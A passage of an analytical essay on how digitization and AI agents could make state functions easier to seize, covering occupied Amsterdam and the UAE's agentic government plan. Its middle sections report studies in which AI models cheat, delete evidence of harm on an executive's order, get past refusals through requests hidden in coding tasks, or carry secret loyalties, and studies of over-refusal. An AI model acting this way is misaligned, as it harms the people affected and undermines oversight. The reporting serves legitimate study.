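The Dutch resistance fought the register by forging documents and destroying records. The largest forgery operation, led by the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen, produced some 80,000 false papers. But anyone who checked a forged card against the register could detect it, so on March 27, 1943, van der Veen and others entered the Amsterdam registry disguised as policemen and set off explosives among the cards. Sympathetic firefighters were slow to put out the fire and then used more water than they needed. Even so, the attack destroyed only about 15% of the records, and the Germans executed 12 of the participants. The attack probably saved many people, although deportations had begun the previous summer.

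The occupiers also kept a central file of identity card records in a villa in The Hague, which they could use to detect forgeries even if the local register had burned. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the villa at the resistance's request, destroying much of the file and killing about 60 people, most of them staff. The second set of paper records helped the occupiers, as a backup of the Afghan payroll would have helped the Taliban.

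Most Dutch officials stayed in their posts. Government instructions from 1937 told them to stay during an occupation as long as this served the population more than the enemy, which became hard to judge once the persecution began. In 1920, by contrast, the German government had plainly told its officials to refuse Kapp's orders. Dutch workers did strike against the persecution in February 1941, mostly in and around Amsterdam, but the Germans crushed the strike within days. Kapp's soldiers had also fired on crowds, but his government had neither the will nor enough reliable troops to break a strike of millions. Braver Dutch clerks might therefore still have failed to stop the occupier, but the case does show that a complete, orderly paper register can be very useful to a usurper.

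### Coups and the UN's digital index

The raw pattern is that coups are more common in countries that use more paper, the opposite of what one might expect if paper protected states from seizure. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's dataset, *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), contains 457 coup attempts, about half of them successful. Africa and Latin America account for more than two thirds of the attempts, and Europe for under 3%. Soldiers carried out successful coups in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023. All seven countries scored below the world average on the UN's E-Government Development Index, which Denmark, Estonia and Singapore led in 2024.

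This does not show that digitization prevents coups, because digitized states also tend to be richer. Imagine 100 poor states, of which 20 are digitized, and 100 rich ones, of which 90 are. Suppose that over a decade 20% of the poor states and 1% of the rich ones face a coup attempt, whether or not they are digitized. About 18% of the paper-based states would then face an attempt, roughly four times the 4.5% rate among digitized ones, even though digitization has no effect in this example.

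Income does seem to matter. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), John Londregan and Keith Poole found that coups are much more likely in poor countries, and that one coup makes another more likely. Repeated coups may also cause a low digital score by keeping a government from building reliable computer systems. Regime type is another problem for the comparison, because long-established democracies have very few coups and tend to score well on the index.

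The UN index is also a poor measure of how vulnerable a government is to AI-enabled seizure, because it does not measure whether one administrator can change every pension. It averages scores for online services, telecommunications and human capital. The human capital score depends largely on literacy and schooling, so a country can raise its overall score by keeping children in school longer.

The coup data also leave out self-coups, because Powell and Thyne count only attempts to unseat the sitting executive. South Korea ranked fourth on the UN index when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, but his attempt would not count as a coup under their definition. If linked systems mainly help leaders already in office, this comparison would miss the effect.

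In *The Value of e-Government for Fragile States*, Sagar reviewed 68 articles on digital government and found a lack of research on political control.

### What paper costs

A clerk with the discretion to refuse an unlawful order can also use it to demand bribes for approving lawful claims. According to several studies in Sagar's review, digital government reduces corruption. One examined OPEN, an anti-corruption system that let citizens see the rules, made procedures uniform and tracked officials' decisions. Some researchers Sagar cites consider it fairer to take people out of the decision altogether, which would remove the discretion that the friction argument relies on.

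A bribed official can falsify a paper record, and correcting it can take years. In the 1970s Lal Bihari, a farmer in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, applied for a loan and learned that he was officially dead. An uncle had bribed an official to record Bihari's death so that he could take over Bihari's land. Bihari campaigned until 1994, when the state recognized him as alive. A signed digital record might have shown who made the entry and when, but it would not have shown that the entry was false.

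Forgery was a benefit of paper under the German occupation, but it helps usurpers too. During the Kapp Putsch, Otto Meissner, an aide to the president, traveled with genuine letters of recommendation from both sides. He showed whichever suited the men who stopped him at roadblocks, who had no quick way to check what else he was carrying.

Paper is also easy to lose. In 1973 a fire at a US records center in St. Louis destroyed between 16 and 18 million military personnel files. The government had no duplicates, so many veterans had to prove their service from other documents. Digital records can also be lost if nobody copies them, as happened in the Daejeon fire, but copying the paper files in St. Louis would have been an enormous job.

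### How many people a usurper has to replace

Most of the protection in these cases came from people who refused to cooperate. The Dutch cards were on paper, and the occupier still used them effectively. Kapp failed because officials, workers and eventually his own side's police would not support him. Refusal can also work in a highly digitized state. South Korean lawmakers voted to lift martial law within three hours of Yoon's declaration. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

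Paper slows a usurper down, but the delay helps only if courts, newspapers or strikers can act in the meantime. The more important effect is probably indirect, in that a state that runs on paper needs more people to carry out an order. Kapp would have had to replace undersecretaries in every ministry, as well as cashiers and typists, and he could not even fill his cabinet. At the US Treasury, the official who opposed giving DOGE access was gone within days, and the department needed only one person to take over his duties. Digitization reduces the number of people a usurper has to win over or replace, and AI that does officials' work could reduce it further.

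A digital state can restore some of this protection by requiring several officials to approve a sensitive change, but two officials offer little more protection than one if the same minister can dismiss both. In 1920 the undersecretaries, the bank and the unions answered to different people, and Kapp could not dismiss them all.

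## When AI carries out the work of officials

AI could reduce the number of people someone needs to seize power. The size of the reduction depends on whether the AI advises officials or decides in their place, and on who writes its instructions.

### From caseworkers to AI agents

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes the first part of this change in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials decided each case themselves. Later they filled in forms on a screen, and the software narrowed their choices. Eventually the software made the decisions, and the remaining staff built the system, ran it or answered questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis called this a system-level bureaucracy and argued that discretion had moved to the people who turned the law into code.

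While a fixed-rule program can apply only the conditions written into it, an AI agent can read a landlord's letter, judge whether a family's circumstances are exceptional and draft the reasons for a decision. The agent has something like the discretion that Lipsky saw in welfare workers, but it works under instructions that an administrator can write in ordinary language.

| | Who can refuse an order | Who can see it | Who can change the instructions |
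|---|---|---|---|
| Officials using software | Every caseworker | Every caseworker, and anyone they tell | Managers, through guidance that caseworkers interpret |
| Software applying fixed rules | The lawyers, programmers and managers who change the rules | The same team, and anyone with access to the code | The same team, usually through a formal software release |
| AI agents with discretion | The administrator, and perhaps the AI | Anyone with access to the instructions and logs | The administrator, or the supplier through a new model |

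### Cutting off one group

Suppose a minister wants to stop paying housing benefit to a religious minority without changing the law. If 400 caseworkers decide the claims, all of them have to find excuses to reject these families. If each has an independent 5% chance of exposing the minister's order, an average of about 20 would do so, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 800 million.

If software applies fixed rules, five people might be enough to seize a state function: the minister's adviser, a lawyer, a programmer, a tester and the manager who approves the release. If each independently has a 95% chance of keeping the plan secret, there is a 77% chance that all five will. With AI agents, the adviser and one administrator could do it, and the chance that the plan stays secret rises to 90%.

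However, an AI agent might refuse, which a fixed-rule program cannot do. If the agent has a 60% chance of complying, the plan's chance of success falls to 54%, which is worse for the minister than fixed rules. But every agent runs on the same model, so the administrator has one refusal to overcome instead of hundreds, and he can reword the instruction and try again. Three independent tries raise the plan's chance of success to 84%. He can start each try with an agent that has no record of the last one, whereas a caseworker who has refused remembers the request and may warn her colleagues.

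Thousands of families would still notice that their money had stopped, and a journalist could compare their cases. Uncovering the pattern can take years, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, using a risk model that counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. Officials reviewed the high-scoring claims without being told why the scores were high. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Nobody was trying to seize power, but the case suggests that human review offers little protection when reviewers cannot see the basis for a decision.

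### A president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that practical limits have restrained American presidents more than the Constitution has. No president can supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it or not know what the president wants.

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could remove such limits, including these four. Attacks by foreign AI systems could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could let the government punish every breach of laws that Congress expected prosecutors to enforce selectively. The government could flood the public with personalized propaganda. Secret military systems could take action before Congress heard about it.

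The fifth mechanism is control over the executive branch. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against his priorities. It could also produce a position for him on matters he has never considered, such as a rule on wetlands permits. Rozenshtein calls this a "cognitive proxy." The name "Unitary Artificial Executive" refers to the legal theory that the president must control the whole executive branch.

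He says today's technology is sufficient for all this. His main example of the fifth mechanism is DOGE's use of a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to its emails. This is evidence that AI can monitor staff on a large scale, but not that officials would treat a model's prediction of what the president wants as an order. As long as officials make the decisions, they can ignore the model's output much as they have ignored memos. The mechanism would be far more powerful if AI agents made the decisions.

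In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, sees the greater risk in a single model inside the Oval Office that draws information from every department. DiNapoli points out that most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president does not legally have to follow. Such a model could help a president plan a self-coup, but the president would still need people or AI systems to carry it out.

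*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter published in Lawfare, focuses on AI that replaces the people who carry out orders. Officials who refuse to break the law have some legal protection, and those who obey an illegal order may be prosecuted under the next president. An AI agent has no job to lose and no fear of prison, and it would also be less likely to leak. The abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because people inside the government spoke up, but O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect agencies to build AI systems that keep secrets.

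The authors also worry that AI could finish an unlawful operation before a court could block it, leaving the victims to sue afterwards. Courts were already too slow to keep up with DOGE, whose staff worked at human speed. Finally, an AI agent could hack a politician's accounts without revealing that it worked for the government. The authors base these arguments on incentives and offer no measurements. They do not oppose government AI, and some of them want it to have an expansive role.

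### Singular and secret loyalty

An AI workforce could end up loyal to one leader even if nobody was planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure to make government AI follow the law. But a head of state also has lawful authority, and an instruction to obey both the law and the president does not settle what to do when they conflict. In one of their scenarios, an army hurriedly deploys robots that are trained to follow both but not told which comes first, and the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on the system that will replace them. Managers decide the limits would reduce productivity too much, so the system will do anything legal, which may include hiding a loyalty in the next model.

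Singular loyalty would also change what happens after a coup. A usurper normally has to keep his supporters content, but could replace even them with AI. Strikes like the one against Kapp would be much less effective, because a government whose ministries ran on AI could keep making decisions and payments. It would still need people, or very capable robots, to run the trains and the gasworks.

Secret loyalty is harder to oppose because nobody outside the plot knows about it. Officials can resign in protest when a president demands obedient AI, but not when they believe the software is neutral. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. A small state that rents a model from a foreign company is unlikely to get such access. The main danger of singular loyalty there comes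 from the state's own leaders, while the danger of secret loyalty comes from the supplier or anyone with influence over it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related claim that does not depend on anyone plotting to seize power. It argues that governments serve citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and companies that use it paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, even if elections continued. The paper compares this to oil states that can ignore their populations.

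Dependence on citizens is not the only thing that keeps a government accountable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still democratic, probably in part because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. But if Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, a state that has replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI would be easier to seize and harder for its citizens to take back.

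### Experiments on obedience

The best comparison of human and machine obedience is in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025). In the main experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report the results of ten die rolls. Higher reports earned the writer more money, up to six cents a roll. The researchers gave the instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, whom they paid to comply. They then repeated the comparison with a tax game in which underreporting income took money from the Red Cross.

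Across the two games, humans carried out about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 60–95%. In the die-roll game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The gap remained when humans received the instructions meant for the models and the models received those meant for humans.

Warnings reduced cheating in the die-roll game, but vague ones had little effect. Three of the four models still mostly cheated after a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, but in a ministry the user might be the person who wants the rule broken.

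Another result, which may matter more for government, is that people were less honest when they gave a machine less explicit instructions. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, about 15% chose full accuracy. A minister could similarly tell an AI system to cut spending on benefits without naming the group he expects to lose them.

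The stakes were tiny, and the participants were strangers online, without the colleagues, oath or pension of a civil servant. All four models are also old. A newer test, *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), put 16 models in charge of monitoring staff messages at a fictional company. A whistleblower who has found fraud writes that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then says the employee has been dealt with permanently and asks the AI to delete the employee's messages. Each model faced the scenario ten times.

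The models deleted the evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve did so in at least half of their runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Newer models were not reliably better, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview complied in nine runs out of ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time, although it had almost always cheated in the dice test by Köbis and colleagues, so a ministry cannot assume that a model that passes one obedience test will pass another. The results also come from a single scenario, in which the models had instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits.

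*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested the advice models give rather than the actions they take. On average, 24 models refused 23.6% of requests for help gaining power in ways that would take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% of requests when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. Some of these requests resemble ordinary ambition, such as wanting a rival's job, so a low refusal rate is not always a failure.

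The models refused more often when the requester claimed to be an AI agent, so AI officials might be more likely to refuse orders from other AI officials. But *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in lower-status roles complied with unsafe requests more often than agents in higher-status roles. A ministry's hierarchy could therefore make its AI agents more obedient.

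A usurper could also hide the purpose of his order. In Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, Andy Hall asked leading models for help with authoritarian projects. Some refused direct requests, but all complied when he hid the request in a programming task. Anthropic has since adopted the test, according to Free Systems, and its Mythos model seems to do better. An instruction to suspend every account on a list may look like routine maintenance, so a model could carry it out without detecting anything wrong.

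### Advice and authority in practice

As of April 13, 2026, the US government's inventory of its AI uses had 3,611 entries, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact because they can influence decisions that affect people's legal position or material circumstances. Of these, 215 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at Homeland Security. But a tool that only ranks claims for an official to decide also influences decisions, so these figures do not show how often AI makes the final decision.

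In a survey of British public-service professionals cited by *Read and Ignore* (2026), 45% said their area of work used generative AI, and only 32% reported clear guidance on it. *Read and Ignore* tested AI agents in four simulated public-service settings and left them to decide what to do. The agents read the records but rarely acted on them, and some of their documents contradicted budget figures they had been given. They seldom exceeded their mandate. Agents this passive would be of little use to a government or to someone trying to seize its functions, although they might do better with a specific order.

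Estonia mostly uses AI for advice. Its best-known project, Bürokratt, is a network of chatbots that answer questions on agencies' websites. The unemployment fund uses a model to estimate how likely a client is to find work, and a counselor decides what support to offer. In 2022 the justice ministry denied widespread reports that it was developing a robot judge. Fixed-rule software has a more direct role. When a birth enters the population register, the social insurance agency's software works out which family benefits the parents can receive and offers them without waiting for an application. Someone who wanted to exclude a group from family benefits would gain more from controlling that software than from controlling the chatbots.

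In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the e-Albania portal, as the minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. AKSHI, the IT agency that responded to the 2022 cyberattack, developed the assistant with Microsoft. Diella has less legal authority than a minister's title implies, since the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The government gave few details about human oversight. If Diella comes to choose the winners of tenders, the people who control its instructions will have considerable power over public money, and losing bidders will find it harder to learn who used that power.

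### Law-following AI and its limits

One proposed safeguard is law-following AI, which would refuse an unlawful order even from the official it serves. Its advantages are that no minister could threaten it with dismissal and that it would refuse the same order in every office at once.

But AI that follows the law is hard to build. Rozenshtein says developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Results are not encouraging even for copyright, a fairly narrow body of law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that AI agents and humans broke copyright at similar rates under neutral instructions. When both were explicitly told to respect copyright, the agents were substantially more likely than the humans to choose protected material.

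A self-coup is a deeper problem, because an AI system that followed the law perfectly would also follow any new law the leaders passed. German officials faced a similar problem in 1933, when the president lawfully appointed Hitler chancellor.

A stronger argument for AI is that its instructions can be logged. A minister can give a human official an unlawful order in a corridor, but he has to give it to an AI agent in a form that a computer can store. The log could be excellent evidence if someone outside the ministry can read it. In Estonia's banking case, the queries were traceable for years before anyone objected. The Lawfare agenda asks whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically, which would replace some leaks from human officials. A president could veto a law requiring these reports, or classify the logs.

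Uniform refusal can also hinder people who resist a usurper. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help people evade rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The most helpful of 18 model configurations helped in 58% of cases, and the least helpful in 7.7%. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* found that models refused 34% of requests for political criticism of governments that punish such speech, compared with 14% for governments that do not. An AI clerk that behaved like these models might well have refused to forge an identity card in occupied Amsterdam.

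Human officials also obey unlawful orders. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that Weber's ideal official carries out an order as if he agreed with it. Most Dutch officials stayed at their posts under the German occupation. In Australia, government lawyers warned in 2014 that it would be unlawful to calculate welfare debts from averaged income, but the government did so from 2015 to 2019 in a scheme known as Robodebt. An AI that refused half of all unlawful orders might do better than many real ministries. But officials who refuse an order that their colleagues carry out can become witnesses, and an AI workforce that obeys may leave none.

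All these safeguards depend on who controls the model. An agency administrator can usually rewrite the model's instructions, and its supplier can replace it overnight. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can retrain it until it stops refusing. Hall concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

A government that rents a model cannot easily remove the supplier's safeguards, and Davidson and colleagues note that it cannot change the supplier's terms of service on its own. This protects citizens from a minister who would misuse the model, but leaves the state exposed to the supplier. Hosting a fixed version on government machines reduces that exposure but makes it easier for a minister to remove the safeguards. A reasonable compromise would be to require an audit office that the minister cannot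 dismiss to approve every new model and every change of instructions.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying AI for military systems from several suppliers. In the housing benefit example, giving each ministry a different supplier would not protect the families, because the minister needs only the model that handles their claims. Requiring a second supplier's model to approve any mass change to payments would help more. If each model had a 60% chance of complying, independently of the other, both would comply 36% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because models from different companies can share the same failing, as most of the models Rivasseau tested did. The second model would also add little protection if the same administrator wrote the instructions for both.

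## Digital government in the Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates wants to be the first country to hand much of its officials' work to AI agents. In April 2026 it announced that half of its federal government would run on AI agents within two years. Like its neighbors, it is ruled by families whose members hold the main offices of state. An AI workforce there could make the ruler harder to remove, or give a great deal of power to whichever relative or supplier gained control of it.

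### The 50% target

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan at a Cabinet meeting on April 23. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he was acting on directives from the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, who is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi. The president's brother Sheikh Mansour oversees the program, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the task force carrying it out. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a personal reason to hurry.

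The April announcement promised AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making." The strategy the Cabinet approved on November 25 seems milder. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes a transition to models "supported by" AI agents across 50% of operations, services and procedures. A tax office where an agent only fetches documents for a human auditor could fit the November description, but not the April one.

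None of these Cabinet announcements explains how to count the 50%. In May the Cabinet told each ministry to form a team, headed by its minister, to set targets and choose indicators (Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). The ministers therefore help choose the measure by which the government will judge them. If a ministry offers 100 services, and ten simple renewals account for 80% of applications, automating those ten would cover 10% of its services but 80% of its applications.

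Internal operations such as finance, procurement and audit have their own 50% target, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports that the Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs are aiming for 75%. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at Reem Finance, said 50% was achievable if the figure included services in which AI only assists. He thought trust and accountability would still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

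The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, has given the clearest explanation of the figure. He said the government had mapped all its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. He also said it was "a red line" for an agent to affect someone's livelihood (Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*).

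The red line will be hard to draw. A new government assistant called Mira will initially focus on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A foreign worker who cannot renew his permit may lose his job and then his right to stay. If Mira only collects applications and an official decides them, it stays within the red line, at least formally. But if it wrongly rejects an application as incomplete, the worker could lose his livelihood even though Mira made no decision on the permit itself.

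### What the government had delivered by November

Most of the program was still a plan at the end of November 2026. The government launched its first four agents on May 20, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who answers the public, and the tax agent is meant to improve data checks. Al Gergawi said at the time that his ministry was also using around 140 AI assistants on an existing platform.

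More than four months into the two years, the first phase had consisted of building skills, surveying the government's work and setting priorities. Ministries had submitted projects for the government to launch in the next phase, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Mira is due in March 2027.

Some of the other targets are hard to take literally. The November strategy includes a target of improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, and in May Al Gergawi set a target of 100% for decisions. If accuracy means the share of decisions that are right, an office that already gets more than half right cannot improve by 100%. The plan to train 80,000 federal employees is more concrete, and the government has tied the training to promotions and appointments.

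### FedAI and its suppliers

The agents are supposed to run on FedAI, a platform shared by all federal bodies, which the Cabinet approved together with the strategy. Ministries will use it to build agents and share them with each other. At least 90% of the government's agents and models are to run on secure government infrastructure. FedAI's National AI Gateway will provide a single point of access.

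The risk from a hostile administrator depends on how the gateway works. An Arabic statement from WAM describes a catalogue where ministries can look up approved suppliers, existing uses and technical requirements. Gulf News describes a gateway that provides access to the AI models themselves. An administrator of a catalogue could steer ministries toward a bad product. If every request to a model passed through the gateway, the administrator might be able to read, block or redirect requests to a different model.

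Every federal AI agent has to connect to Al Olama's "control tower," which records each agent's actions and reasoning. People and AI systems will audit the records continuously. This would make it harder for a junior official to misuse an agent in secret. Al Olama described only logging and auditing, but if the tower can also stop agents, whoever runs it could paralyze several ministries at once. If it can change their instructions, that person could command the agents.

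On November 27 the government named 17 partners for FedAI. They include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM, the Canadian AI company Cohere, the telecom operators Etisalat and du, and several smaller firms. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) calls them the first group, so more may follow.

Four of the 17 companies on the list are the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 and its subsidiaries Inception42, Core42 and Presight, so the list is less diverse than it looks. Inception42 makes software for building and running government agents, and Core42 supplies the models and computing they run on. In July, Inception42 and Microsoft agreed to make their agents work on each other's platforms (WAM's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations* (2026)). The connection is convenient for ministries, but a flaw in it could expose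 customers of both companies.

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers and his national security adviser. An important supplier, the security services and the ruling family are therefore not independent checks on one another. There is no public sign that Tahnoun is disloyal, and the president may well have wanted someone he trusts in charge of the company.

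### Abu Dhabi's plan and Saudi Arabia's Absher

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, has its own government and its own AI plan. It aims to be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, and in January 2025 it announced a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for a strategy that includes moving entirely to a sovereign cloud and automating all government processes. Its app, TAMM, offered more than 1,100 public and private services by October 2025. That month the government launched a tool that let every employee build AI applications without writing code, according to WAM's *Abu Dhabi launches groundbreaking no-code ‘AI-in-a-box’ platform at GITEX Global* (2025). The tool was to reach all departments by mid-2026. Spreading the work this way lets more people see how the applications behave, but it also lets many more people make a damaging change, so the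 permissions behind the tool matter a great deal.

Saudi Arabia's interior ministry runs Absher, an older system that does not need AI. Residents use it to renew passports, pay traffic fines and handle other routine business. Until 2019 it also let a male guardian decide whether a woman could travel abroad. He could allow one trip or several, set an end date, withdraw his permission, and receive a text message when she used her passport. Border officers acted on what the system showed them.

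Before the Absher app, guardians signed paper forms to let women travel. The app made it much easier to withdraw permission at short notice, but it also helped some women to escape. In 2019 the sisters Maha and Wafa al-Subaie said they had used their father's phone to give themselves permission to leave. They briefly controlled one small state function, because the airport officers let them through and their father could not reverse the permission in time.

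In August 2019 the Saudi government changed the law so that women aged 21 and over could get a passport and travel without a guardian's consent. The system that had enforced the old rule at every airport could then enforce the new one. Guardians could still report a woman to the police as absent from home. Until a 2021 reform, which excluded domestic workers, many employers also controlled whether their foreign workers could leave the country.

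Absher shows how a government can exercise control through a service that people need for other reasons. A Saudi woman could not simply boycott it, because she needed a passport. Anyone who took over the interior ministry could also keep chosen opponents in the country without winning over each border officer.

### Oman, Qatar and a Saudi succession

Control of the state's records and services did not decide any of three well-known changes of power in the Gulf.

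In Oman, Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father, Sultan Said bin Taimur, on July 23, 1970. A small party of armed men entered the palace in Salalah, and the wounded sultan signed his abdication and flew out of the country. British officers commanded the sultan's army and supported Qaboos. In *Monsoon Revolution* (2013), the historian Abdel Razzaq Takriti argues from British archives that Britain was deeply involved in planning the coup. At the time, Oman had only three schools and hardly any government offices to seize.

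In Qatar, Crown Prince Hamad bin Khalifa deposed his father on June 27, 1995, while the emir was in Switzerland. Hamad had been defense minister since 1977 and already ran much of the government. He announced the change on television and claimed the support of the ruling family. His father lost power even though he still controlled very large sums of state money abroad, which the new government had to go to court to recover. An attempt to restore him failed in February 1996.

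In the Saudi case, the king changed his heir lawfully, at least in form, so it was not a coup. In June 2017 King Salman replaced Crown Prince Mohammed bin Nayef with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman. The New York Times reported that court officials had summoned Mohammed bin Nayef to a palace in Mecca, taken his phones and pressed him through the night to give up his posts. Saudi officials denied that he had been pressured. A council of senior princes approved the change with 31 of 34 votes.

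Mohammed bin Nayef was also the interior minister. His ministry ran the police, the passport system and Absher, and he had long experience in counterterrorism. None of this helped him that night, because the king could dismiss him and the guards obeyed the king.

The political scientist Michael Herb argues in *All in the Family* (1999) that Gulf monarchies have lasted because ruling families fill the key ministries with relatives, who have a shared interest in keeping the family in power. When relatives quarrel over the succession, most of them join whoever seems likely to win, since the winner will hand out the offices. In Herb's account, a few dozen princes behave much as soldiers do in Singh's account of coups.

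### How much a ruler or a rival would gain

Some people would expect automation to entrench these rulers. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* warns that AI decisions would face little oversight in a country with no democratic checks and limited press freedom. Davidson and colleagues' argument about loyal AI workforces also applies, because a ruler who needs fewer officials has fewer people who can refuse him. Al Gergawi expects the 80,000 trained employees to do the work of 800,000. If he is right, about 8,000 employees could do the government's present work, although he says AI will not replace people.

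The three cases suggest that officials were not the main threat to rulers. In Oman and Qatar, sons overthrew their fathers, and obedient tax agents would not have prevented that. Cutting official jobs might even weaken a Gulf ruler, because secure government posts are one of the main ways these states share oil income with citizens. A citizen who loses his post has less reason to be loyal.

Monitoring could do more to protect a ruler. Logs of officials' instructions to their AI agents might show that a minister is secretly moving money or looking up the guards' schedules. But a few relatives can plot face to face, and a control tower for AI agents would not record that. Monitoring also protects whoever receives the reports, who may not be the ruler. A security chief who reads them first can hide his own plans and expose his rivals'.

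The opposite concern is that a relative or supplier who controlled FedAI, the shared platform, could reach many ministries at once, much as the SolarWinds intruders could. To rule, he would still need the family to accept him and the armed forces to obey him. A foreign supplier could stop services but has no claim to the throne. In the UAE, the platform covers only the federal government. Abu Dhabi owns its oil and Dubai has its own police force, so taking over the federal AI agents would not give anyone control of either.

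The platform would probably be most useful to a usurper after he had won. In November 2017, five months after Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince, his anticorruption committee detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. Banks froze well over a thousand accounts. On the day of the first arrests, the king also dismissed the prince who commanded the National Guard, a force separate from the regular army. A state with linked registers and obedient agents could find and freeze a rival's property, permits and payments even faster. In Herb's terms, relatives would then have more to lose by backing the losing side, which should make them more cautious about starting a fight and quicker to desert a ruler who seems to be losing one.

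### The drone strikes of March 1, 2026

On March 1, 2026, before any of the new agents had started work, Iranian drones struck AWS data centers in the Gulf. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran at the end of February. The drones hit two of the company's three zones in the UAE directly, and a nearby explosion damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Each zone has its own buildings, power and cooling so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the design was not meant to survive the loss of two. The strikes were a clear case of common-cause failure, because the design protected against ordinary accidents but not against an enemy who could choose several targets.

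The third UAE zone kept running, though some of its services also had problems. The delivery company Careem, two payment firms and several large banks reported disruption. Tom's Hardware attributes these outages to the strikes, but it was unclear whether the strikes had directly caused the banks' problems, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

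The evidence that government services failed is weaker. Amazon said the damage had impaired services that businesses, financial institutions and "government entities" relied on, but neither article names a public service that went down. Ministries may have kept their most important systems elsewhere, or had outages they did not announce. The safest conclusion is that the strikes disrupted private firms and affected some government customers to an unknown degree. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, and AWS would not comment on that.

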